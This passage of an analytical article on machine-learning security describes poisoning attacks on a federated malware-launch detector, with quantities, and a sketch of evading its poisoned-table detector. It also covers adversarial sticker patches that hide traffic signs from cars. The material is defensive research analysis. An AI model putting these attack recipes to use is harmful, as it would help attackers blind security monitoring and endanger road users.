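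Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on randomly chosen rare pairs. When they added exactly the number of launches the formula gave, the attack worked about half the time, because the other clients' counts had changed by the next update. Adding 20% more made it work every time. The number needed varied a lot, but a few hundred or a few thousand launches were enough when one of the two programs had a total count only in the tens of thousands. Under the formula, less common programs have fewer launches expected by chance, so the attacker has to fake fewer.

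Another attack reports negative launch counts. The totals for the parent and the child are in the denominator of the score, so lowering them raises the score. The attacker can't stop honest clients from reporting their launches, but he can offset them by reporting −100,000 launches. This moved pairs into category 1 in 70% of cases, and into category 20 (category 3 on the 1-to-10 scale) in 80% of cases where that was the goal. The attack was hard to calibrate, and sometimes the score became negative, which put the pair in the most suspicious category. An aggregator can stop the attack by rejecting tables that contain negative counts, since no honest machine could produce one.

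The subtlest attack shifts the category thresholds and leaves the target pair unchanged. Because the categories are percentiles, a launch looks less suspicious if enough other launches score below it. Kirichenko and colleagues combined the 100 most common parents with the 100 most common children to form 10,000 pairs, then calculated how many launches of each pair they could inject while keeping its score below the target's. For one target in F-Secure's test, this took 616 pairs with about 15 launches each, or 9,047 launches in all, and moved the target from category 50 to category 30 (from 6 to 4 on the other scale).

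The target stopped there because the 9,047 injected launches are 0.04% of the total. At least that share is now below it, which puts it in the 0.01% to 0.1% band in the table of cut-offs. For a second target, the researchers injected 345,466 launches, about 1.5% of the total, and it fell from category 40 to category 10 (from 5 to 2). Reaching category 1 this way would take about 2.2 million. The smaller injection is easy to hide among an average client's 91,007 launches, but the larger one is nearly four times that number. An attacker who had compromised the client with 5.6 million launches could have hidden it there.

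Anyone monitoring the thresholds would probably have noticed the larger attack, which made the low-scoring part of the distribution about thirty times denser. Kirichenko and colleagues think the smaller attack could be mistaken for ordinary day-to-day changes in what people run on their computers.

The Word attack plants a backdoor, because PLD would classify nearly all other launches as before and fail only on the pair the attacker chose. In a real product, other layers of protection might catch the attacker even if PLD raises no alert, but PLD was meant to catch exactly this kind of launch.

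### Building a detector for poisoned tables

Marchal and colleagues describe their defence as an example of a general four-step method. Analysts work out the threats to the model and its training, build real attacks that carry them out, define features that separate poisoned tables from honest ones, and train a detector on those features. The three attacks above came from the first two steps.

They based the features on what the attacks have in common. Inflating a count and moving the thresholds both require the attacker to report many launches that currently have low scores, so a poisoned table has an unusually large share of its launches in the suspicious categories.

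They ignored category 1, which contains only common launches, and computed two numbers for each of the other nine categories. The "sum" feature is the share of the client's launches that fall into the category. The "max" feature is the share that belongs to the most frequent pair in the category. This gives 18 features, each between 0 and 1. An inflated count should show up in a max feature because one pair dominates its category, while thousands of small injections should show up in the sum features.

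In a check on 500 honest tables, adding 1,630 launches of one pair from category 6 raised that category's max feature from about 0.00001 to between 0.01 and 0.1. The other plotted max features stayed the same. Adding 60,862 launches spread over many rare pairs changed the sum features for categories 6 to 8 by a similar amount.

The detector itself is an elliptic envelope. It treats each table as a point with 18 coordinates, assumes that the points from honest clients follow a bell-shaped distribution, and draws an ellipse around them. Anything outside the ellipse counts as poisoned, and the aggregator leaves it out of the sum. In the usual form of the method, the distance from the centre is

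$d^2(x) = (x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$

where $x$ is the table's 18 features, $\mu$ their average over the training tables, and $\Sigma$ a matrix that records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Dividing by the variation means that a deviation counts for more in a feature that hardly ever changes. A setting called contamination fixes the share of the training tables that the method should treat as abnormal. A higher value makes the ellipse tighter.

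F-Secure had no examples of real poisoning attacks, so Marchal and colleagues trained their detector, an elliptic envelope, on honest tables only. They compared it with two other methods that also learn only from normal data. On 4,500 poisoned and 500 honest tables, the elliptic envelope found every poisoned table at a contamination of 0.01 and wrongly flagged three honest ones. A one-class support vector machine raised slightly fewer false alarms, but they chose the envelope because it is simpler and less likely to fit quirks of the training data. They rejected the third method, an isolation forest, because a small change in its settings could cut the share of attacks it found from 100% to about 80%.

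### Why five attackers are enough to defeat robust averaging

Researchers have proposed many defences that replace the sum or average with something that extreme values influence less. These methods, known as robust aggregation, don't try to identify the attacker. Marchal and colleagues tested three of them.

- The median takes the middle value that clients report for each pair.
- The trimmed mean discards the largest reports for each pair, in different runs the top 10%, 30% or 50%, before combining the rest.
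- Weight normalisation scales every client's table so that its counts add up to 1, which gives all clients the same influence. Here the researchers combined it with trimming 10%.

The researchers used 3,149 tables from 16 September 2020 and chose five rare pairs as targets. Only one to five honest clients had reported each pair, and each pair's total count was between 2 and 24. The attacker calculated the injection from the previous day's global table.

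| Aggregation | Target's category when one client inflates its count | Target's category when five clients do so | Average change in category with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 or 2 | 1 | None (this is the reference) |
| Weight normalisation | 1 to 3 | 1 or 2 | 0.75 |
| Trimmed mean, 50% | 4 or 5 | 1 for four targets, 4 for the other | 1.13 |
| Median | 5 | 1 for four targets, 5 for the other | 0.92 |

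Before the attack, the targets were in category 6 or 7 under the plain sum. The median and the heavy trimmed mean do well against one attacker but fail against five, even though there are 3,149 clients. Nearly all of those clients have never seen the target pair, so only the clients that report it affect the result.

For example, three honest clients had reported the command prompt starting cabarc.exe, a tool for compressed archives, 24 times in total, or an average of eight times each. If one attacker reports an enormous number, the median of the four reports is still about 8. Multiplying that by the four clients gives 32, which is the count that the median produced in the experiment. With five attackers, five of the eight reports are false, so the median is also false. The count in the experiment was then 153,584, or about 19,200 for each of the eight clients.

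The attack failed on only one target, Microsoft Teams starting Outlook, which five honest clients had reported. One more attacker would have been enough, and with ten attackers every target ended up in category 1. In general, the attacker needs more clients than the number of honest clients reporting the pair. Any anomaly detector is vulnerable in this way, because the events an attacker wants to disguise are the ones few others report.

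None of the three methods fully protected against the attack that moves the thresholds, even with a single attacker. The plain sum and the robust methods all left the targets in category 4 or 5. Most of the injected pairs appear in only one table, so there is nothing for the median to compare them with.

Kirichenko and colleagues had recommended weight normalisation in their first account so that no client could outvote the others by reporting larger numbers. When Marchal and colleagues tested it, normalisation also reduced the influence of honest clients with large tables. The attacker needed fewer launches than under the plain sum for three of the five targets, and more for the other two. This is a good argument for testing a defence on the system it is meant to protect, even when the reasoning behind it sounds fine.

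The last column of the table covers reliability when there is no attacker. Marchal and colleagues rebuilt the global table with each method and compared the pairs that fell into category 1 or 2 in either version. The robust methods moved each of these pairs by about one category on average, and some by as many as five. A defence that moved a rare pair from category 6 to category 1 would produce the result an attacker wants, even without an attack.

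Marchal and colleagues treat these changes as damage because earlier tests had shown that the plain sum was good at detecting malicious launches. They didn't measure how many real break-ins each version would miss, so their evidence is indirect. Their conclusion is still plausible, because a median of three clients' reports is a poor estimate.

### Finding the poisoned tables

The fourth existing defence in the comparison, AUROR, looks for poisoned contributions and discards them, as the elliptic envelope does. For each feature, it splits the clients into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspicious, because most clients are assumed to be honest. Marchal and colleagues ran AUROR on their 18 features and set it to discard any client that landed in the smaller group at least four times. In its original tests, on images of handwritten digits and traffic signs, AUROR had found every attacker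 when 10% to 30% of the clients were malicious.

For the single-attacker tests, the researchers poisoned 1,000 of the 3,149 tables, using one attack at a time, and counted how many poisoned tables each method found. Precision is the share of flagged tables that were poisoned.

| Test | AUROR | Elliptic envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated count: poisoned tables found, of 1,000 | 875 to 1,000 | 1,000 for every target |
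| Inflated count: precision | 68% to 72% | 85% to 87% |
| Moved thresholds: poisoned tables found, of 1,000 | 664 to 963 | 1,000 for every target |
| Moved thresholds: precision | 62% to 72% | Above 99.5% |
| Inflated count shared among 50 clients: found, of 50 | 7 to 47 | 49 or 50 |
| Tables discarded on a day without an attack, of 3,149 | 568 | 241 |

The envelope is clearly better on every row. It missed one table out of 50, but this mattered little. Patel explains that the 50 clients had divided the fake launches between them, so the missed table carried only 2% of what the attack needed. A miss matters much more when one client carries out the whole attack. Marchal and colleagues argue that a defence then has to find 100% of poisoned tables, because an attacker who can choose which machine to compromise will look for one whose table gets through.

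Their figures for false alarms are harder to accept. They report that AUROR wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest tables in one week, which would be about 56 of the 18,736 tables measured. But on 16 September, a day in the same week, AUROR discarded 568 of 3,149 tables (18%) when there was no attack.

AUROR's precision figures are inconsistent with the 0.3% false positive rate. In the test where AUROR found all 1,000 poisoned tables, its precision was 72%, so it flagged about 1,390 tables, of which about 390 were honest. That is about 18% of the 2,149 honest tables in the test. In the tests with only a few dozen poisoned tables, it also flagged more than 500 honest ones. The 0.3% is therefore either a mistake or the result of running AUROR differently, for example on the whole week at once, which would change how it grouped the clients. Marchal and colleagues don't explain the difference. The difference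 matters because the envelope's false positive rate on the same week was 6.1% at one setting, so anyone who compared only these two rates would choose AUROR.

The envelope's results also depend on its contamination setting. Its false positive rate was 6.1% at 0.05 and 0.1% at 0.001. The researchers used 0.05 for all the tests with inflated counts, including those with many attackers, and 0.001 for the tests with moved thresholds. They then ran the detector for three months at 0.001. The perfect score against inflated counts and the low rate of false alarms therefore came from different settings. The closest test of the detector they ran is the earlier comparison on 4,500 poisoned tables, where the envelope missed 23 at 0.001. That is a good result, but the researchers themselves argue that an attacker needs only one poisoned table to get through.

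### What an attacker who knew the features could do

The attacks on PLD were adaptive in one respect. When the aggregator used the median, for example, the attacker calculated his injection from a global table also built with the median. He also spread his launches over up to 50 clients, which made each client's table look more normal.

But he never tried to stay inside the ellipse. Marchal and colleagues designed the 18 features to expose the attacks they had built, then tested the detector on attacks of the same kinds. Because the detector learns only what honest tables look like, they hoped it would also catch attacks nobody had thought of, but their tests can't confirm this.

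A rough calculation suggests that an adaptive attacker would start by scaling up the honest counts in its clients' tables. All 18 features are shares of the client's total, so multiplying every honest count by 36 leaves them unchanged. Suppose an attack needs 1,630 extra launches of a pair in category 6, as in the check on 500 tables, and the attacker divides them among 50 clients, or about 33 each. An average table has 91,000 launches, or about 3.3 million after multiplying by 36. The 33 extra launches are then 0.00001 of the total, which is the normal value for that feature.

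Nobody has reported trying this on PLD, and it might fail. The 50 inflated tables would add more than 160 million launches to the global sum, which could change the score the attacker has to reach, and anyone watching the totals would notice. The aggregator could also reject very large tables, but that would exclude the honest client with 5.6 million launches. Still, the calculation requires only the published description of the features, and the attacker is already assumed to control "a few dozens" of clients.

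*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences against poisoning in federated learning and found six common mistakes in how researchers test them. About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which models resist poisoning unusually well, and about 40% used only simplistic attacks. AUROR fits this pattern, since it scored perfectly on digits and traffic signs but then failed on F-Secure's tabular data. Marchal and colleagues avoided the MNIST problem by using real data from the system they wanted to protect, but their attacks are relatively simple.

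The stronger attacks in this literature set out to look like honest clients. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 poisoning attacks and 17 defences, describe one called MinMax. In ordinary federated learning each client sends an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters. The MinMax attacker chooses a harmful update $g_m$ that moves the model as far as possible in the wrong direction, on the condition that

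$\max_i \lVert g_m - g_i \rVert \le \max_{j,k} \lVert g_j - g_k \rVert$

where the $g_i$, $g_j$ and $g_k$ are the honest updates. In other words, the harmful update is never further from an honest one than the two most different honest updates are from each other, so a defence that looks for outliers by distance has no reason to reject it. The right-hand side grows when honest clients differ more, and the attacker then has more room. This gives a precise reason for SHERPA's advice to examine how far customers' data resemble each other.

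Zhang and colleagues also report that even crude attacks, such as sending random noise, notably affect basic outlier detection like AUROR, while more robust statistics, including the median, can stop them. In PLD, by contrast, AUROR beat the median against several attackers. The most likely reason is that PLD's data is sparse, with only a handful of reporters for most pairs. When clients train a neural network, each one usually sends a value for every parameter, so every parameter has an honest majority.

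With data as sparse as F-Secure's, an attacker needs only five malicious clients. Khan and colleagues, like many other researchers, assume that 20% of clients are malicious, which would be about 630 out of 3,149.

Some of the newer defences resemble the elliptic envelope. *GShield* (2025) groups clients by how similar the directions of their updates are, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the honest ones, and filters out updates that don't fit it. The paper presents this as a remedy for settings where honest clients differ a lot. *GuardFed* (2025), by contrast, argues that statistical methods in general work when clients have similar data but get much worse when the data differ, particularly against stealthy attacks that adapt to the defence. It points to methods that evaluate each update instead of only comparing it with the others. In some of these, the server keeps a small set of trusted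 data to evaluate updates with. F-Secure could perhaps do this with launches from its own machines, but a small trusted set would contain few of the rare pairs that attackers care about.

Most strong attacks need the malicious clients to exchange information and synchronise their updates, which takes effort and can expose them. *XFED* (2026) describes an attack in which each malicious client works alone, without seeing anyone else's update or knowing which defence the server uses. According to the paper, the attack got past eight defences on six benchmark datasets and did more damage than six earlier attacks. The experiments concern classifiers, so they don't show that the elliptic envelope would fail on F-Secure's tables, but they weaken the idea that a defender can rely on attackers having to coordinate. PLD's attackers hardly needed to coordinate, since each of them could read the global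 table and divide the injection by the number of clients.

No one knows how likely such attacks are. In 2020 Marchal and colleagues wrote that almost nothing was known about practical attacks on widely deployed machine learning. They recommend estimating what an attacker would have to spend, since an attacker must either break into existing clients or buy new licences. Five clients are enough to defeat the median, so the licences would not be a large expense for a criminal group.

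### What the protections cost the customers

Marchal and colleagues ran the elliptic envelope on an experimental version of PLD from 5 July to 5 October 2020. About 40,000 clients sent a table each day, and the detector discarded 20 to 80 of these tables. The discarded tables held at most 0.15% of all launches. The researchers had trained the detector once, on more than 250,000 tables from June, and its performance didn't decline over the three months. Training it rarely also gives attackers fewer chances to poison the detector itself.

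They assumed that no attack took place in this period, so every discarded table counted as a false alarm. Most came from clients that the detector flagged only once. But a few dozen clients were flagged between 10 and 45 times, and the researchers looked into 20 of these:

| What they found | Clients |
|---|---|
| Servers running repeated maintenance tasks | 5 |
| Rare but harmless software that launches many processes | 4 |
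| PLD newly installed, with no history yet | 3 |
| New software, updates and troubleshooting | 3 |
| Security testers deliberately attacking the machine | 2 |
| A malfunction that launched the same process again and again | 1 |
| A user doing unusual work, such as analysing malware | 1 |
| Nothing abnormal | 1 |

Marchal and colleagues argue that leaving these tables out can improve PLD. The malware analyst and the security testers were running malicious processes on purpose, and PLD shouldn't learn that such launches are normal. Even harmless rare launches could help an attacker hide on other customers' machines.

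This is a fair point for the average customer, but it's less attractive to the owner of one of the five servers. That server's normal behaviour never enters the global table, so PLD may keep treating it as suspicious, and an administrator who gets the same false alarm every night may stop reading the alarms. The detector then becomes less reliable for the most unusual customers, while its overall figures hardly change. The researchers suggest lists of permitted launches or separate global models for servers and other unusual machines. Either would help, but someone would have to identify the customers who need it.

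Finding out means looking at what people do on their computers. Federated learning is popular partly because it avoids this. Google uses it to improve word prediction on phone keyboards, and Kirichenko and colleagues list among its advantages that clients don't have to share potentially sensitive data. This advantage is weaker than usual in PLD, because the local model itself records which programs ran and how often. This record could show that somebody uses a screen reader, and so probably has poor eyesight. The researchers inspected the launches and could tell that one user was probably analysing malware.

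The envelope needs this access because the aggregator has to calculate the 18 features from each client's own table. An attacker who calculated them himself would send normal values. Some cryptographic methods let a server learn the sum of all the tables without seeing any single one, which would protect the customers' privacy but make it impossible to check the tables one by one. Most of the defences that Khan and colleagues classify also run on the server and process the clients' updates before combining them.

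A customer such as a public hospital would have to justify this monitoring to its staff under Article 8 of the European Convention. The monitoring does improve security, so the dispute would be about whether a less intrusive method would be enough. For example, a program could calculate the 18 features and delete the table once the aggregator has added it to the sum, and people could look only at the tables that the program flags. The number of people affected would depend on the contamination setting. With 40,000 clients, a false positive rate of 6.1% would expose about 2,400 honest tables a day to inspection, and a rate of 0.1% would expose about 40. The lower rate is much better for privacy but may let more attackers through. SHERPA's advice to consider a managed monitoring service when the automatic detector isn't precise enough would also reduce privacy, because more people would see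 more of the customers' data.

Two of the other protections that Kirichenko and colleagues propose raise the same problem. Comparing each client's table with its earlier tables can reveal a sudden change, but it misses small injections and doesn't help if the attacker controlled the client from the start. It also requires the company to keep a history of every customer's launches, which Marchal and colleagues rejected for PLD as too expensive. Strong authentication makes it harder to create fake clients, but Kirichenko and colleagues note that it isn't possible where participants have to remain anonymous. Of their proposals, only rejecting negative counts places no burden on honest customers.

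## Traffic-sign recognition in cars on sale

Attacking F-Secure's detector required putting false numbers into its training data, but an attacker can make a car misread a road sign by putting a sticker on the sign, without altering the model or its training. Many new cars use a camera behind the windscreen and a neural network to detect traffic signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of such a system at 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. The simplest systems show the sign to the driver on a display, and some cars, such as Teslas, can also react to it.

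### Why a small change can fool a model

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are, by adjusting the model's parameters. To craft an adversarial input, an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input so that the loss goes up. For a model $f$, a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$, and a loss $L$, he looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

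$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\,y)$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change $\delta_i$ to each pixel too small for a person to notice. A program usually approximates the solution in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts back any change that exceeds $\varepsilon$.

A linear model makes it easy to see why this works. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, and a positive score means "stop sign". To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and he changes each pixel by 0.01, which is 1% of the range from black to white, the score falls by

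$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$

The attacker's change to the picture lowers its score from 0.8 to −0.2, so the model no longer labels it a stop sign. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.01, because most of its small effects cancel out. A model can therefore handle grainy camera images well and still misclassify images altered by someone who knows its weights.

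For small changes to its input, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model with the gradient as its weights. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, suggest that the weakness may come from the structure of the networks and not just from poor training. If so, more training data won't remove it.

A sticker on a real sign has to work while the car approaches, so the attacker maximises the average loss over many views of the sign:

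$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\,\big[L(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y)\big]$

Here $t$ is one view of the sign, for example from 20 metres away, slightly from the left, at dusk, and $T$ is the whole range of such views. At each step the program picks some views at random and averages their gradients. The change also no longer has to be invisible, since a passer-by will probably take it for graffiti. The attacker limits it to the area of a few stickers and lets the colours inside vary freely.

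All of this requires the model's parameters, which carmakers don't publish. The attacker therefore makes the pattern on a surrogate, a similar model that anyone can download, and hopes it also fools the car. Researchers call this a transfer attack.

### Stickers on stop signs, 2017 to 2019

In the best-known demonstration, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and made a model label it as a different sign of their choice. This worked in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

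The sticker group had attacked a classifier, which chooses a label for a picture. A car needs a detector, which also has to find the sign in a street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) was a reply to the group's work, and the group then published a version of its attack for detectors. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions.

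Wang and colleagues reviewed earlier tests of printed signs and stickers on commercial systems and found that each had used a single car model, though these results had made sign attacks look like a general danger to cars.

### Four cars on a parking roof

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars. They don't reveal which ones, but list five candidates: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Car 1 recognised stop signs, cars 3 and 4 recognised speed-limit signs, and car 2 recognised both.

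Wang and colleagues tested three published hiding attacks, which are meant to keep the system from detecting a sign at all: RP2 (the sticker group's method), SIB and FTE. None of the teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and asked the original researchers for advice. On research models, the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals or better. They made each pattern twice, with two different surrogate models, and stuck the printed patches on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign.

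The tests took place on the roof of a parking garage on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign, farther away than it could normally detect it, and drove past at 5 mph, three times per pattern. An attack counted as successful if the system failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. Without patches, every car recognised its signs every time.

| Attack | Success against other research models, in the original paper | Patterns that fooled car 1 (stop sign) | Patterns that fooled car 2 (stop sign) | Patterns that fooled cars 2, 3 and 4 (speed limit) |
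|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked, each in all three runs. That is a success rate of 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had the highest published rate and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, but it failed in every test. RP2, with the lowest published rate, reliably hid a stop sign from car 2, though the same methods did not affect that car's reading of speed limits. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from the literature, so a manufacturer has to test its own car on each type of sign to know whether it is vulnerable.

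Wang and colleagues ran each combination only three times. By the calculation that the bank's testers used, three failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 63%. Wang and colleagues think more runs would have given the same results, partly because the system gets many chances to detect the sign during each approach. Thirty runs per pattern would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the light would have changed in the meantime. They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because it counts every car from all five candidate brands, and they tested one model from each of four.

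### What the car remembers

Part of the explanation may be that some cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 treated the sign as still there until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

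A car with this kind of memory needs to detect a sign only once, which makes real signs harder to hide and fake ones easier to pass off as real. Let $d$ be the distance from which the model can detect the sign, $v$ the car's speed, and $t$ the time it must detect a sign before remembering it. The car gets about $m = d/(vt)$ chances to detect the sign. If an attack succeeds independently at each chance with probability $x$, hiding a real sign succeeds with probability $x^m$ and showing a fake one with probability $1-(1-x)^m$. With $x$ at 50% and five chances, hiding works about 3% of the time and faking about 97%.

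In practice $x$ changes with distance, so Wang and colleagues divide the approach into $n$ stretches and measure the share of frames $f_i$ in which the attack works in each:

$\text{hiding} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad \text{faking} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$

They applied the formulas to attacks on research models whose parameters the attacker knows. RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres away. When memory was taken into account, its success rate fell to 6.6%, while FTE's fell from 47.5% to 5.2% and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. SIB can also produce fake signs, which succeeded 87.6% of the time with memory, and still 64.2% of the time when the attacker knew only a surrogate model.

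The multiplication assumes that success in one stretch doesn't make success in the next more likely. If it does, which seems plausible for the same sticker on the same sign, hiding the sign is easier than the formula predicts. The formula also implies that the parking roof was a hard place for the attacker. Over a 30-metre approach with $t$ at one second, a car gets about 13 chances to see the sign at 5 mph and fewer than three at 25 mph. An attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would succeed in 24% of approaches at 5 mph and 75% at 25 mph, so the low success rate on the roof may not hold on a street.

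Memory can't explain the differences between the cars either. Car 1 resisted all six attacks on the stop sign without showing any evidence of memory, and car 2, the only car that failed, did remember stop signs. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor. They couldn't examine other causes in closed commercial systems and left them to later work.

They didn't test fake signs on the cars, although by their own analysis these are the greater danger. Other researchers have tested cars with fake signs made of light. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes a 2020 demonstration in which a car on autopilot stopped in the middle of the road because a digital billboard showed a road sign for a split second.

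### Tests from 2026

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a way of training sign classifiers to resist patches. The experimenters taped two printed bars, covering about 19% of the surface, to a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary classifiers got 6 of the 16 cases right, and the same four with the new training got 12. The result is promising, but the sample is small and the camera was only 0.76 to 4.58 metres from the sign. A car at 25 mph covers 4.58 metres in about 0.4 seconds, so it should have read the sign before getting that close. The paper leaves testing against attackers who adapt to the new training for future work.

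Other researchers are testing vision-language models, which take in both images and text, as drivers. Conventional systems have separate parts for seeing, predicting and planning, but a vision-language model can do all three. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) attacks several open-source systems of this kind in the CARLA driving simulator, using patches optimised without access to the models' internals. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a patch made for one such model also fools others. Both papers concern research systems. If carmakers adopt this design, the parking-roof results may not apply, because a single model that turns images into driving decisions need not contain the separate memory for signs that Wang and colleagues found.

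### Scoring a sign attack the industry's way

A carmaker can't sell a new model in the EU without type approval, an official certificate that the design meets the rules. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity one of the requirements. VicOne, a car security company, says in its guide *UN R155 compliance* that the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. Manufacturers must run a system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. They are also responsible for their suppliers because, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, only manufacturers can obtain the approval.

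The usual way to do the risk analysis is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021. The team goes through much the same stages as the bank did, but where the bank rated likelihood, it works out the steps an attacker would take and rates how feasible they are. UL Solutions' *Threat analyses and risk assessment in practice*, a guide from a testing company, gives the risk value as impact times feasibility. Feasibility depends on the time, expertise, product knowledge, equipment and opportunity that the attacker needs. For a patch that hides a stop sign from car 2, a team might write:

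| Item | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Asset | The car's correct reading of stop signs |
| Damage | The car crosses a junction without stopping and hits a cyclist |
| Impact | Severe, 4 on a scale of 1 to 4 |
| Time | Weeks, to rebuild a published attack |
| Expertise | High, since the researchers released no code |
| Product knowledge | None beyond what is public |
| Equipment | A computer and a colour printer |
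| Opportunity | The sign stands unguarded day and night |
| Feasibility | Medium, 3 on a scale of 1 to 4 |
| Risk value | 4 × 3 = 12 out of 16 |

Pavlitska and colleagues reach a similar result for an attack in which a sticker on a vehicle makes a car's model register the road as empty. They rate the impact high, the feasibility medium because the attacker has to get close, and the risk high. They suggest adversarial training and other work on physical robustness as protection.

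The feasibility factors help compare attacks. A policy brief from UC ITS, the University of California's transport research institute, describes an attack that works technically but needs about $10,000 of equipment, which anyone on the street could see the attacker setting up. The brief therefore rates its risk in daily life as low. A sticker, by contrast, costs almost nothing and stays in place after the attacker has left.

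However, the five factors describe what the attacker needs, not how often the attack works. This makes little difference for a stolen password, which either opens the account or doesn't, but the same patch with the same scores fooled car 2 and failed on car 1. A team that scored both cars from the form alone would give them the same risk. A software update can also make the rating out of date, because a retrained model may resist the old pattern and fail on a new one. A TARA for a model should therefore include a measured attack success rate, with the speed, distance and lighting of the test, and the manufacturer should measure it again after each update.

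Teams carrying out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) have little data to work with. Grosse and Alahi (2024), in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, reviewed over 170 papers and rated attacks by exposure and severity. They called for more realistic evaluations and for more research on whether attacks transfer between models, on whole systems, and on attacks during training. A TARA team would have to fill these gaps by guessing. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and rest on neither incident data nor a panel of experts. They rate the poisoning of training images as easy and therefore high-risk, although experts questioned by Bitton and colleagues scored poisoning fairly low.

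According to the NIS Cooperation Group, Regulation 155's catalogue of threats explicitly includes the manipulation of sensor inputs. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* still criticises the regulation for ignoring what is specific to AI and proposes 50 additional technical requirements. The two descriptions are compatible, since a regulation can list a threat without specifying how to test a neural network for it. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, does cover robustness testing.

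### Accidents, attacks and the way to a crash

Car engineers had a procedure for accidental failures long before they had one for attacks. For the hazard analysis in the safety standard ISO 26262, they rate how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and whether the driver could still prevent the harm. The second rating assumes that failures coincide with these situations by chance, but an attacker can choose the situation.

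Suppose, to use invented figures, that 60 cars of a vulnerable model pass a certain stop sign every day, and that these cars miss one stop sign in 1,000 by accident. They will then miss this sign about once every 17 days. If someone puts a patch on the sign that fools the cars every time, they will miss it 60 times a day until someone removes the patch. The average failure rate would hardly change, as with the bank's fraud filter. The NIS Cooperation Group knows of no recorded attack on the AI inside a car, so by that average, weak security has so far made cars little or no less reliable for drivers. The group adds that such an attack would be hard to prove, so the record may be incomplete.

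Attacks also weaken the usual remedy for sensor failure, which is to add a backup sensor. If two sensors fail independently, each once in 1,000 times, both fail at once only once in a million times, but an attacker who can deceive both removes this benefit. The NIS Cooperation Group cites experiments from 2025 in which researchers fooled lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, from 110 metres away on vehicles driving at 60 km/h.

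Pavlitska and colleagues also rate objects that make no physical sense, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, relatively low as a safety problem but higher as a security problem, because an attacker can produce them on purpose. They recommend doing the safety and security analyses together. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes an earlier way to do this, in which security experts join the safety engineers and add their own prompts to the list that the team works through.

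A misread sign leads to a crash only if nothing else corrects the error. A map that includes a stop sign would expose an attack that hides the sign from the camera. Maps are less useful against a fake speed limit, because the car also has to obey temporary signs at roadworks, which may not be on any map. Lidar and radar can't recover a sign the camera missed, but they may detect a cyclist in time for the car to brake. For 12 of the 13 brands, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the car combines the camera with other sources when reading signs. Maps couldn't have helped on the parking roof, because the researchers had put the signs there themselves.

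A driver who is watching the road still sees a stop sign with some odd stickers on it, so a hiding attack that keeps the sign off the dashboard display does little. The attack matters more when the driver has come to rely on the display, and most when the car drives itself. Pavlitska and colleagues give adversarial inputs the worst rating for controllability because highly automated cars have no driver to fall back on. UN Regulation 157, the first set of international rules for cars that let the driver hand over the driving, covers lane keeping on motorways, especially in traffic jams. Stop signs are rare there, but fake speed limits could still do harm.

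### What the right to life asks of regulators

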